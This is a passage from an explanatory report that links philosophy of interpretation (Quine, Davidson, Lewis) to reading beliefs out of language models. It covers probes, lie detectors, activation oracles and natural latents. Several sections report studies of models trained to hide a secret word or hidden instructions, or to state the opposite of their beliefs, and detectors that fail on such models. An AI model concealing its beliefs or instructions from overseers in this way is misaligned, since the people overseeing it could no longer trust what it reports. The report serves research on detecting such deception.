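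Linear mappings are not entirely safe either. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine giving a language model an extra neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman. Nothing later in the model uses this neuron, so the model behaves exactly as before. Elsewhere in the same layer, another quantity determines whether the next verb is singular or plural.

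Suppose, using invented values, that the model continues with "is" when grammatical number is negative and "are" when it is positive. "The man next to the counter" has a gender of −1 and a number of −0.5. "The woman next to the counter" has a gender of +1 and the same number, so both sentences continue with "is". Suppose a mapping then treats the sum of gender and number as one feature and gender minus number as another. The sum is −1.5 for the man and 0.5 for the woman. If you copy the woman's sum into the man's sentence and keep the man's difference of −0.5, you get a gender of 0 and a number of 0.5. The verb changes to "are", as if the model chose verbs by gender.

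The gender neuron carries the information, the model uses the number quantity, and the mapping combines the two into one feature. Sutter, Yao and colleagues also found features like this without adding any neurons, in experiments on grammatical agreement and on adding two-digit numbers. An ordinary behavioural check would expose the feature in the imaginary example, because replacing "man" with "woman" in the sentence doesn't change the verb.

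Geiger and colleagues think the best way to decide which mappings to allow is to look at generalisation and prediction. A good mapping should keep working on cases that nobody used to find it, unlike the mapping that failed on new names. Evans similarly complained that translating a word as "rabbit part" required a new repair for each new adjective. Generalisation is probably the most useful test in practice, but it doesn't remove the problem in principle because, by the theorem, some mapping for the wrong algorithm works on every possible input.

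*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) also recommends matching each step of the algorithm to a separate group of variables, penalising mappings that ignore real causal influences, and intervening on several variables at once. According to the paper, these precautions reduce the risk of contrived mappings but do not eliminate it.

Lewis would probably have called all this a search for missing constraints. On his view, a proof that any network runs any algorithm shows that we have left something out of our account of what running an algorithm is. (He later added one himself, the preference for natural candidates with which he answered Putnam's permutation argument.)

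### When do two interpretations count as one?

Some rival explanations may differ only in wording, so it would help to know when two are equivalent. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other.

Researchers can't check every network, so they use an approximation. They make variants of two networks by changing parts that don't affect the task, which should leave each network's algorithm unchanged. They measure similarity by how well a linear function converts one network's activations into another's. If a network is no more similar to its own variants than to the other network, the two networks probably share an interpretation. The test doesn't require knowing what that interpretation is.

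To test the method, Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers is a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four sort the list first, and two use counting to detect duplicates. They made 100 networks for each algorithm. On a scale from 0 to 1, pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs that combined a sorting network with a counting network averaged 0.01. They also compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on sentences like the one about the mango. Average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, which fits earlier findings that the families solve this task differently.

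This definition should merge explanations that differ only in their labels. It presumably would not merge the two XOR algorithms that passed the swap test on one network. That network seems to fit both, but someone could build another that fits only one, so the algorithms are different claims. The method measures similarity with linear functions, so we can't use it to judge whether the preference for linear mappings is justified.

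Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite Quine and Davidson in arguing that evidence can only narrow the possibilities to a group of explanations, and that this group depends on what you can do to the system. They compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which you can tell apart with a magnet but not by looking at them or weighing them. They add that the precision needed depends on the task. Sorting inputs into two classes needs much less than editing a single piece of knowledge, which requires finding the element that stores it.

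### Indeterminacy or underdetermination?

So far, these results show only that present tests underdetermine interpretation. Quine's indeterminacy would require rival interpretations that fit all the facts about a network. In the most striking cases, anyone with access to the network can rule out one rival by checking a fact that the test leaves out. A model with random weights can't complete the sentence about the mango, so it isn't running an algorithm that completes it. The added gender neuron affects nothing later in the model, so it can't determine the verb.

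A few cases may be indeterminate. Once you know that a neuron's activation rises with the number of inputs that are 1, nothing else about it may settle whether to call it OR or AND. This matters little, because we can drop both labels and say what the neuron does. The choice between the two XOR algorithms also matters little, because they compute the same output for every input in different ways. The unit that responds to the unplugged alarm is more troubling, because the predictor has made a mistake on one reading of the unit but not on the other.

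Quine could still appeal to the theorem about unrestricted mappings. If any mapping is allowed, swap tests can never decide between two algorithms that solve the task, so we have to exclude some mappings on other grounds. If we exclude complicated mappings only because simple ones are convenient, the choice of algorithm is partly a convention, as he thought the choice of translation was, but if simple mappings are better evidence of what the network is doing, there is a fact to discover. Quine and Evans's defenders disagreed in much the same way over the rabbit example. Evans's side has a new argument in the case of networks, because researchers can try a mapping on a network with random weights to see how much of the fit comes from the mapping alone, which nobody could do with Quine's speakers.

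## What have attempts to read beliefs out of language models found?

Since 2022, researchers have tried to automate the interpreter's work on language models. They usually train a probe, a program that converts the model's activations on a sentence into a number for how true the model takes the sentence to be. Training searches for a mapping that makes the beliefs attributed to the model consistent, correct, or both. Consistency and correctness are the two parts of the principle of charity, and researchers first tried each alone.

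### Consistency as the only clue

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to do without human answers, because a model trained to match our answers may learn our mistakes. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". The language model processes both, and the probe converts each set of activations into a probability that the text is true. Call these *p*⁺ for the "Yes" text and *p*⁻ for the "No" text. Training adjusts the probe to make this loss as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

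(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The term on the left measures consistency, and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 to everything, so the term on the right measures confidence, and is small only when at least one of the probabilities is. Here is the loss for the two texts about cats, with four invented pairs of outputs:

| *p*⁺ ("Yes") | *p*⁻ ("No") | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
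|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

To get an answer, you average *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻. In the row with 0.8 and 0.3, that gives (0.8 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.75, so the probe's answer is yes. The row below it has the same loss, but the answer there is that cats are not mammals.

The loss tests for the coherence half of charity but not the correspondence half. It doesn't depend on what cats are, so a probe that gets every question wrong can do as well as one that gets every question right. Burns and colleagues therefore scored each probe with its answers as given and with them reversed, and kept the better result. They also pointed out that conjunctions could in principle show which version is right. If you swap true and false throughout, "and" starts to behave like "or", much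 as "oder" revealed the reversal when we tried to reverse the meaning of everything Kurt said.

CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, averaged over five models and ten sets of questions. The models' own answers, corrected for a bias towards one option, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained on the right answers reached 83.7%. In a smaller test, starting the prompt with several wrongly answered questions lowered the accuracy of the model UnifiedQA from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of CCS on the same model's activations did not fall. The model's activations seemed to still encode the right answers while its output followed the bad examples.

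### A banana, a shed and Alice

CCS rests on the idea that few features of a language model other than truth have this consistency. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no property of a question has it. For example, a probe could give 1 to the "Yes" text and 0 to the "No" text when the question contains the letter Z, and do the opposite when it doesn't. The two numbers always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero. But this probe would wrongly answer yes to "Are zebras fish?" and no to "Are cats mammals?"

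They also proved that you can take any probe, even an imperfect one, and reverse its answers to whichever questions you like without changing a slightly corrected, symmetrical version of the loss. The two middle rows of the table show such a reversal for a single question.

Like the theorem about matching any network to any algorithm, these results show only that bad mappings exist. A simple probe may be unable to compute them, or training may never find them. So Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments, mostly on Chinchilla, a language model from Google DeepMind. They used prompts that asked whether a film review was positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each one. The accuracy of CCS and two other methods that use no labels fell to 50% on the reviews, no better than guessing. Many of the CCS probes instead predicted perfectly which word had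 been added.

Real data doesn't end in "Banana", so Farquhar and colleagues next inserted a sentence giving the opinion of a character called Alice, again choosing it at random. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. The researchers acknowledge that the probes may have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end of the text matched the one in Alice's sentence.

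Their third experiment makes that explanation unlikely. The prompt showed Alice sorting texts by topic. She sorted them correctly unless the topic was a company, in which case she gave a wrong answer because she dislikes capitalism. The prompt then presented a new text without Alice's answer. When the new text was about a company, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given, and most of the others gave the right one. The probes differed only in the random numbers their training started from. The other two methods did better here and usually gave the right topic.

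A character's opinions, such as Alice's, are a bigger problem for coherence tests than an irrelevant word such as "banana". A model trained to predict what people write would benefit from representing what different people believe, including political groups, superstitious people and particular celebrities. Each of these sets of beliefs can be about as consistent as any beliefs the model itself has, so more consistency tests would not pick out the right one. Collin Burns had suggested that there would be few enough candidates for researchers to go through one by one, but Farquhar and colleagues expect too many for that. Davidson's interpreter knows that one person is speaking, whereas a language model's activations may contain the opinions of several.

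*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) identifies where CCS went wrong. Before training, CCS subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from those of each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. This is meant to remove the most prominent difference between the two groups, which is the last word. CCS then assumes that the next most prominent difference is knowledge. That is sometimes true, which is probably why CCS did as well as it did on ordinary data.

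### Probes trained on known facts

Researchers have also tested the correspondence half of charity on its own. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on thousands of statements labelled true or false, about topics such as animals, cities and companies, and tested each probe on a topic left out of its training. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated this with a model from Meta and got similar results, including 83% accuracy on scientific facts. When they negated statements of this kind, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 41%.

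That is worse than guessing but better than the roughly 17% expected from a probe that ignored the word "not", so it isn't clear what the probes had picked up. Adding the original facts and several hundred negated statements about companies to the training data raised the figure only to between 53% and 60%. Levinstein and Herrmann also tried CCS on pairs of a statement and its negation. The probes achieved a very low loss but were right only 50% to 57% of the time. In two of the three layers tested, they had mostly learned to recognise which sentence contained a negation, a difference that the subtraction should have removed.

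More varied training data can fix a problem with negation, but Levinstein and Herrmann had a more general worry. People can reliably label only settled, unambiguous statements, which are usually also widely believed, found in textbooks and possible to check online. A probe that detects any of these properties will do well on the test. If some labels repeat popular mistakes, a probe for popular belief will even do better than a probe for truth, for the same reason that training can favour a human simulator.

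Later work supports this. Researchers now routinely include negated statements, and probes trained this way do much better, but they also learn something else. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three language models play 15 characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. They collected 8,916 answers, half given in character and half given as ordinary assistants, and ran earlier probes on these answers.

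They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a true answer above a false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 0 is exactly backwards. Most probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94. But every false answer came after an instruction to play a character, and every true one after an instruction to be a helpful assistant, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore placed both answers after the character's instruction. They also built a test in which the true answer breaks a rule. For example, the model has to add 7 and 6 and put the result in square brackets, and the candidate answers are "(13)" and "[11]". These are some of the results for Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta:

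| What the probe learned from | Each answer after its own instruction | Both answers after the character's instruction | True answer breaks a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, with negations | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| The new probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

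On the last test, all the earlier probes scored below 0.5 except one that got true and false backwards on several of the other tests. The earlier probes seem to have learned a mixture of whether an answer is true and whether it follows instructions, which are easy to confuse because a model's true answers normally do both. For the new probe, von Klinski and colleagues added training examples in which the instructions demand a false answer. They acknowledge that this makes its perfect score on the last test unsurprising. Its score on the characters is better evidence. They still expect further confusions to turn up. On a newer model, Google's Gemma 4, one of the older probes passed all the specially designed tests almost perfectly but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character's instruction.

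They also had to decide whose beliefs to look for, the problem that Alice raised. They chose the ordinary assistant's, which they defined as what it says consistently when it has no incentive to lie. This suits their purpose, because a false answer can mislead a user whichever character gives it. But it settles the question by definition, and so offers no independent way to find a belief that the assistant never states.

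### Four standards for a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) conclude from these failures that no single test is enough. They propose four standards and suggest that the better an internal representation meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief.

| Standard | What it asks of the representation | Part of charity |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It is mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer | Correspondence |
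| Coherence | It respects logic and does not change when you reword a sentence | Coherence |
| Uniformity | You can read it in the same way whatever the subject | Neither |
| Use | The model relies on it, as one relies on a belief, to decide what to output | Neither |

Herrmann and Levinstein trace two of their standards, accuracy and coherence, to Davidson. Like him, they apply accuracy only to easy questions, since an interpreter would not start by assuming that a stranger is right about a hard one such as monetary policy. The other two standards, use and uniformity, are not part of charity, but they resemble constraints on Lewis's list, although the paper does not make this comparison. Use is something like Rationalisation, which requires a person's beliefs to make sense of what they do, and uniformity is something like Generativity, which requires one fairly simple set of rules for the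 whole language.

They considered requiring only that a model's beliefs be reasonable given its training data. This standard would be closer to Lewis's and to Grandy's principle of humanity, and it would allow for a model deliberately trained on falsehoods. They rejected it mainly because it is hard to say which false beliefs a model ought to have after training on most of the internet, while testing for truth is fairly easy. They also argue that true beliefs help explain why a model performs well, and that merely reasonable ones do not.

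The standard of use rules out mappings that compute answers the model itself does not use. Levinstein and Herrmann's earlier paper gives the example of an uncle who is always wrong about the stock market. You can forecast well by reversing everything he says, but your forecasts are not his beliefs, because he buys shares according to his own forecasts. To test for use, you change the representation and see how the model's behaviour changes. For example, you could ask the model what to take outside when it is raining and offer an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If it switches from the umbrella to the newspaper when you shift its representation of "Umbrellas help keep people dry" from true towards false, it was probably relying on that representation.

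It is often hard to predict what changing a model's beliefs should do to its behaviour, because the effect depends on what the model is trying to achieve. True beliefs are useful both to a model that aims to help you and to one that aims to deceive you, but the two use them for opposite purposes. The model's goal is therefore another unknown, added to Davidson's problem of working out a speaker's beliefs and meanings together.

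Herrmann and Levinstein describe uniformity as a pragmatic requirement, since we could not make much use of beliefs that we had to look for in a different place each time. But a probe's accuracy on a new subject also depends on uniformity. If a model records truths about cities in one way and truths about vaults in another, a probe trained on cities will give wrong answers about vaults. There is some evidence against uniformity. In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction in the activations that separates true from false can differ even between affirmative and negative statements about cities.

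It isn't obvious that the four standards together would pick out a single representation. Imagine that the predictor for the diamond vault also represents what the guards believe, because it needs to predict whether they will raise the alarm. What the guards believe is mostly accurate and coherent, covers every subject that people ask about, and affects what the predictor forecasts. Only the details of use could tell it apart from what the predictor itself takes to be so. Changing the guards' supposed beliefs should change the forecast about the alarm, while changing the diamond's supposed position should change the forecast of what someone would find on opening the case. (This example is an inference from the standards, and no source discusses it.)

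### Putting activations into words

A probe usually tests for one thing, such as whether a sentence is true. Some newer systems take a model's activations and a question in English, then reply in English, which is much closer to the reporter that Christiano and colleagues had in mind. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) built such a system by further training a copy of the model they wanted to study. The question contains a placeholder for each set of activations. The researchers scale the original model's activations to the same size as the copy's activations at the placeholders, then add them there early in the copy's processing.

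They trained the oracle on about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about the hidden instructions a model had received, such as what tone it was meant to adopt;
- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review is positive or a statement true;
- predicting the words that came just before or after the ones that produced the activations, which needs no human labels.

The tests were quite different from the oracle's training. In one, researchers had trained a model to help users guess a secret word, such as "moon", without stating it. They asked this model for its secret, got a harmless reply, and passed the activations to the oracle with a question about the word. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. In another test, a model followed extra instructions that it had received in code and would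 not reveal. The oracle was right 59% of the time, compared with 52% for earlier methods. Its training had included no activations from specially trained models, and the answers were nowhere in the text, so in these cases it must have read something from the activations. However, it was not trained to express doubt, and it often guesses.

In many other cases, it is less clear where a description comes from. Suppose a model reads a film review and you ask a describing model whether the first model thinks the review is positive. The describing model might reconstruct the review from the activations and report its own judgment. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested this by giving the describing model the original text in place of the activations. On some of the usual tasks, the activations added nothing to what it could work out from the text. Success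 on those tasks is therefore not evidence that a description reports anything specific to the model it describes.

The same study designed a harder test, training a model on biographies of invented people and then giving it only a name, so that details such as the person's favourite food could come only from what the model had learned. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the descriptions were then hardly better than chance. They built their own version with 100 invented people, and activation oracles answered correctly about 14% of the time for openly available models and 35% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. Without any training in reading activations, the open models managed about 5%. The oracles therefore recovered some of the information, but not much. The models being studied were themselves inconsistent, answering over 80% of open questions about these people correctly but doing little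 better than guessing on yes-or-no questions about the same facts.

An oracle that reconstructs the text and draws its own conclusion is rather like a human simulator, because it gives the conclusion somebody else would reach from the evidence. This could also be hard to detect, because the oracle starts as a copy of the model it describes. The two will usually reach the same conclusion, so the oracle's description will usually be correct even though it did not read the conclusion from the activations. They will differ mostly where the model has learned something that the copy did not, which is where you would most want a description.

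In *Building Better Activation Oracles* (June 2026), Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues changed the training to discourage this. They took a model's written reasoning, had another language model cut it in two, and asked the oracle questions about the second part while showing it activations from the first. The questions had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part alone. This and some technical changes raised the oracle's score on their own tests from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The answers were less vague and contained fewer invented details, though these remained common.

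Bauer and colleagues also found that asking the same question repeatedly helps identify correct answers. On the secret words, one version of the oracle was right 46.6% of the time. When they asked ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed, 94.3% of the kept answers were right, but fewer than a fifth of the cases produced one. This works because wrong guesses tend to vary, so it would not filter out the errors of an oracle that misread the activations in the same way every time.

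They expect more from natural language autoencoders, which Kit Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in 2026. One model describes an activation in words, another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and training rewards both when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. This needs no human answers and encourages the first model to describe what is really in the activation. Putnam's example of cats and cherries suggests a difficulty, though applying it here is this report's own inference. If the two models consistently swapped the words "cat" and "cherry", the rebuilt activations would be just as close. The models start out using English words in the ordinary way, which probably discourages such swaps, but the reward does not rule them out.

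### From checkable questions to uncheckable ones

Suppose that a probe is right about 10,000 statements on many subjects, including negated ones and ones that a character in the prompt would deny. This shows that the activations contain a lot of information about what is true, and that it can be read in the same way across all those subjects. It also rules out simpler explanations, such as obedience, but not the possibility that the probe detects what a well-informed person would conclude, because that conclusion matches the truth on statements that people can check. Testing ten times as many statements of the same kind would not help, just as perfect labels did not guarantee honesty in the 2026 impossibility theorems.

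Researchers can do better by creating facts that they know but the usual evidence does not reveal, as with the secret words. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) applied this idea to beliefs, using 13 models that said the opposite of what they believed. Cooney confirmed the hidden beliefs from the models' written reasoning and their behaviour on other tasks. Four kinds of lie detector had already worked on models that lied because a prompt told them to, and in a comparison of 31 models they had worked better on more capable ones. On the 13 models with hidden beliefs, every detector that used activations or output probabilities did much worse. A detector that used the written reasoning still scored 82%, partly because the method of confirming beliefs favoured beliefs that show up in writing. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

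That result is discouraging because researchers could check both sets of lies. If success with one kind of lie does not carry over to another checkable kind, it is weak evidence about cases that nobody can check. The probes that failed on negations and on characters had also passed their earlier tests. But researchers have repaired some of these faults, and a probe that passes many such tests deserves more trust than one that has passed only the first.

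Two of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards can also be tested where nobody knows the answer. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but it must be one or the other, so a probe's probabilities for the two should add up to 1. A probe that detected common belief would fail, since hardly anyone believes either. A probe that simulated a sensible person would pass by giving one half to each. (The model may well have no view on the stars at all, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, offer a probe that can sort statements into more than two classes.)

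Use can be tested in more cases, because you don't need to know whether the representation is correct. In the vault example, you could alter what seems to be the predictor's record of the diamond's position, first on runs that people understand and then on one that involves an unfamiliar trick. If the forecasts change in the same way on both, that is some evidence that the predictor still records the diamond's position in the same place on the unfamiliar run, and you can read the unaltered record to see what that position was.

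## Could shared structure in the world single out one translation?

Many of the strange translations discussed so far are possible only because every way of grouping things counts as equally good. "Gavagai" can then refer to everything except a rabbit, and a dictionary can connect "diamond" to a tray of eggs. But real learners favor some groupings over others. A child who has heard "rabbit" a few times applies it to the next rabbit, not to the left half of one. If the world makes some groupings better than others, and good learners find those, people and machines might arrive at the same concepts without anyone arranging it, which would rule out most of Quine's rival translations.

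### Lewis on natural properties

David Lewis answered Putnam's permutation argument in this way in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) and *Putnam's Paradox* (1984). Any collection of things, however miscellaneous, corresponds to a property, if only the property of belonging to that collection. Lewis held that a small minority of properties, such as mass and electric charge, are perfectly natural, meaning that things which share them really resemble each other. Other properties are less natural the longer their definitions in terms of the perfectly natural ones have to be. On his view, a word refers to whatever best combines being natural with fitting how people use the word.

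Putnam's reinterpretation of "cat" applies to cherries in some situations and to cats in others, so its definition has to mention cats, mats, cherries and trees. It makes the same sentences true as the ordinary interpretation does, so how we use the word doesn't favor either. The ordinary interpretation is more natural because its definition is shorter. Putnam could reinterpret "natural" as he did "cause", but Lewis required that the things we refer to be natural, whatever anyone takes the word to mean.

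Lewis's ranking helps more with some of Quine's examples than with others. An arbitrary undetached part, such as half an ear together with some of the tail, is plainly less natural than a rabbit. A rabbit stage is harder to rule out, since it has the same outline as the rabbit, and Lewis believed that lasting objects consist of stages.

Critics object that Lewis just stipulates which properties are natural. You can't judge how natural a property is by the length of its definition until someone has chosen a starting vocabulary. If you start with the word "rabbit", you need a longer phrase, "the world minus a rabbit", for the rabbit's complement, but someone who started with a word for rabbit complements would have to define a rabbit as "the world minus a rabbit complement". Nelson Goodman had made a similar point in the 1950s with "grue", an invented colour word that applies to green things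 examined before a certain date and to blue things otherwise.

Lewis thought that physics discovers which vocabulary names the natural properties. He also thought we need the distinction between natural properties and others to explain what laws of nature and resemblance are. That is a stronger reason to believe in natural properties than to believe that our words refer to them. Two people could also agree about every observation and disagree about which properties are natural, and Quine would probably have said that they differed only in taste. The philosopher Robert Williams raised another difficulty in 2007. A definition of "rabbit" in terms of particles would be very long, so an interpretation on which our words refer to numbers might have shorter definitions and would then rank higher on Lewis's measure.

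### Natural latents

A test of naturalness that needed no favoured vocabulary would answer much of this objection. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) propose something close to such a test in *Natural Latents*. They do not discuss Lewis, so applying their work to his problem is an inference, but they start from Quine's point that models can make identical predictions with completely different internal structures. They also note that babies learn words from a handful of examples, and infer that babies must do nearly all the work of picking out possible meanings before they hear the word.

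They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who give the same probabilities to everything they both observe. Each explains the observations with a latent, a variable in the agent's model that the agent does not observe directly. When can Alice be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses?

Suppose a box holds two trick coins, one with two heads and one with two tails. Somebody picks one at random, tosses it a few times in the morning and tosses it again in the afternoon. Alice's latent is which coin it is. It meets two conditions:

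- **Mediation.** Once you know the latent, the parts of the observations tell you nothing more about each other. If you know that the coin has two heads, the morning's results do not help you predict the afternoon's.
- **Redundancy.** You can recover the latent from any one of the parts. A single toss in the morning shows which coin it is, and so does a single toss in the afternoon.

For two parts X₁ and X₂ and a latent Λ, mediation means that P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). Redundancy means that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent "natural" if it meets both conditions.

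Their theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of X₁ and X₂, and that both latents mediate between X₁ and X₂. Alice can then guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's if and only if hers is natural.

Naturalness is enough because any latent that mediates must settle which coin it is. Suppose Bob's latent is the coin's exact weight, and some weight doesn't determine which coin it is. Among coins of that weight, the morning's tosses would sometimes be all heads and sometimes all tails, and the afternoon's would always match them. Someone who knew the weight could therefore still predict the afternoon's tosses better by seeing the morning's, so the weight would not mediate.

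The redundancy condition is necessary because Bob may use the morning's results themselves as his latent. They mediate trivially, since someone who already knows them learns nothing by hearing them again. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's, she must then be able to recover it from the morning's results alone. Bob could equally have used the afternoon's results, so she must also be able to recover it from those alone. These two requirements together are the redundancy condition.

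If Alice and Bob both use natural latents for the same parts, each can work out the other's latent. A natural latent is also the smallest mediator, in the sense that every other mediator contains all of its information. Wentworth and Lorell therefore expect that systems with limited capacity will often use natural latents when they have to predict one thing from another.

### When the conditions hold only approximately

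An exact natural latent exists only when some relation between the parts holds without exception (for example, the morning and the afternoon always match) and the parts are otherwise independent. Most of the interesting cases are approximate. The temperature of a gas is an approximate natural latent because you can estimate it very precisely from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and distant chunks have almost nothing else in common.

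Suppose we replace the trick coins with one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands tails 90% of the time. The coin's identity still mediates perfectly, but a batch of tosses no longer reveals it for certain. We can measure the remaining uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about the result of a fair toss, and also about which coin we have before anyone tosses it.

| Tosses in each batch | Average uncertainty about the coin after one batch | Most uncertainty that Bob's latent can leave |
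|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 bits | 0.94 bits |
| 3 | 0.14 bits | 0.28 bits |
| 5 | 0.04 bits | 0.09 bits |

The right-hand column applies Wentworth and Lorell's bound for two parts. Once you know Bob's latent, the average uncertainty about Alice's is at most ε_med + 2ε_red. The term ε_red is the uncertainty in the middle column, and ε_med measures how far Bob's latent is from mediating exactly, so it is zero when the mediation is exact. The guarantee is almost useless with one toss in each batch, but with five, Bob's latent nearly determines which coin it is.

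Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1. Carol tosses it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then tosses it another 1,000 times. Knowing the results of the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about which side came up more often in the first. The theorem then implies that knowing the coin's true chance of heads would leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the same thing.

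Most of this uncertainty comes from the roughly 6% of coins that are nearly fair. For those, the winner is close to a toss-up, and for the rest it is hardly in doubt. A small average can therefore hide complete failure in a few cases. If a predictor's state settled whether the diamond was in the vault on 999 runs out of 1,000, and left it a toss-up on the other run, the average uncertainty would be only 0.001 bits. That one run could be the theft that nobody noticed. (Applying the bound to the vault is an inference.)

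### Stipulation again, in the choice of parts

Alice and Bob also have to agree on how to divide the observations into parts. With the trick coins, you could record two tosses as the result of the first and whether the second matched it. You can still work out both results from this record. But the second part is now always "matched", which doesn't help identify the coin, so the coin's identity no longer counts as a natural latent.

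The objection to Lewis therefore returns in a milder form, because the choice of parts now helps single out a translation, as his natural vocabulary did. Wentworth and Lorell usually have in mind parts that are separate in space or time, although their proofs do not require this. Places and times seem a less arbitrary starting point than a list of natural properties, and people and machines may agree on them more easily.

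The theorem does not resolve what Quine called the inscrutability of terms, because "a rabbit is present" and "undetached rabbit parts are present" are two labels for the same latent variable. It helps only with questions about which whole sentences are true.

The theorem also does not show that the function from Bob's latent to Alice's is simple. If Bob tracks every molecule of the gas, his latent determines the temperature, which is an easy average to calculate. Working out from molecules whether a diamond is genuine would take a much longer calculation, so the theorem does not remove Christiano and colleagues' worry about the length of a direct translator.

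### Matching messages by the beliefs they produce

Wentworth and Lorell leave agents with the hard task of matching words to latents. Quine's linguist has to do this without any sentences already paired with translations. Several research groups have tried to translate under the same restriction.

An early attempt was *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017). Andreas and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks to play cooperative games while exchanging messages, each a list of numbers. In one game, two cars had to cross the same area without seeing each other. Nobody knew both English and the networks' code, and the researchers had only records of networks playing with networks and people playing with people, including nearly 400 driving games played by human pairs.

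They treated two messages as having the same meaning if they would lead a listener to the same beliefs about the speaker's situation. A listener can use Bayes' rule to work out the probability of each situation given a message, based on how often a speaker sends that message in each situation. The best translation is the phrase whose probabilities are closest to those of the original message, averaged across the contexts in which the original is likely.

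Their example of a game with shapes shows what this choice rules out. To fill in the details, suppose that the shapes are a large triangle, a large hexagon and a small octagon, all equally likely, and that the listener must pull a lever marked "large" or "small". One language has a name for each shape. The other has only "few", for shapes with few sides, and "many". The word "hexagon" has these possible translations:

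| Translation of "hexagon" | What the listener then believes | Distance from the belief that "hexagon" produces | Lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| "many" | Hexagon or octagon, equally likely | 1 bit | A guess |
| "few" | Triangle, for certain | Infinite | "Large", which is correct |

A translator judged by results would choose "few" and mislead the listener about the shape. Andreas and colleagues chose "many", because they wanted people to form true beliefs about what the networks were communicating. They also proved that if the average distance between the two beliefs, in natural units, is at most D, a listener who makes the best use of the translation loses at most √(2D) of a reward that ranges from 0 to 1. For example, a distance of 0.02 means a loss of at most 0.2.

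In the driving game, a simulated human listener used the translated messages to guess which of two situations a network had been in. It was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for random translations. Translating from people to networks gave 61%, and networks that shared a code reached 85%. The method did better on simpler games about colours and birds.

The method ties each message to situations that the researchers can list in advance, much as Quine's linguist ties observation sentences to stimulations. In the vault example, the researchers would have to list a trick that nobody has thought of, which they can't do.

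*Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (Levy, Paradise and colleagues, 2025) did not use the list. One network saw a photograph and described it in six symbols from an alphabet of 64, and another had to pick that photograph out of ten. The researchers then trained a translation system on a set of these messages and a separate set of English captions, with no message paired with a caption. They scored the results with BLEU, which rates a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short runs of words it shares with a reference.

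The translations scored between 6.08 and 9.21, depending on how similar the ten photographs were. Messages from untrained networks scored 0.071, and translations of real Chinese captions by the same method scored 5.65. Those are low scores, and some translations added objects that were not in the picture. On a different measure, which rates how well a text fits its image, the best set of translations scored 0.191, compared with 0.151 for the untrained networks and 0.29 for human captions. The system therefore recovered some of what the messages were about, but well under half of what a caption conveys.

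Several networks played the same kind of game with the same pictures but started from different random numbers. They seem to have developed different codes, because a photograph that was easy to translate from one code was no easier than other photographs to translate from another.

### How a plausible translation can be the right one

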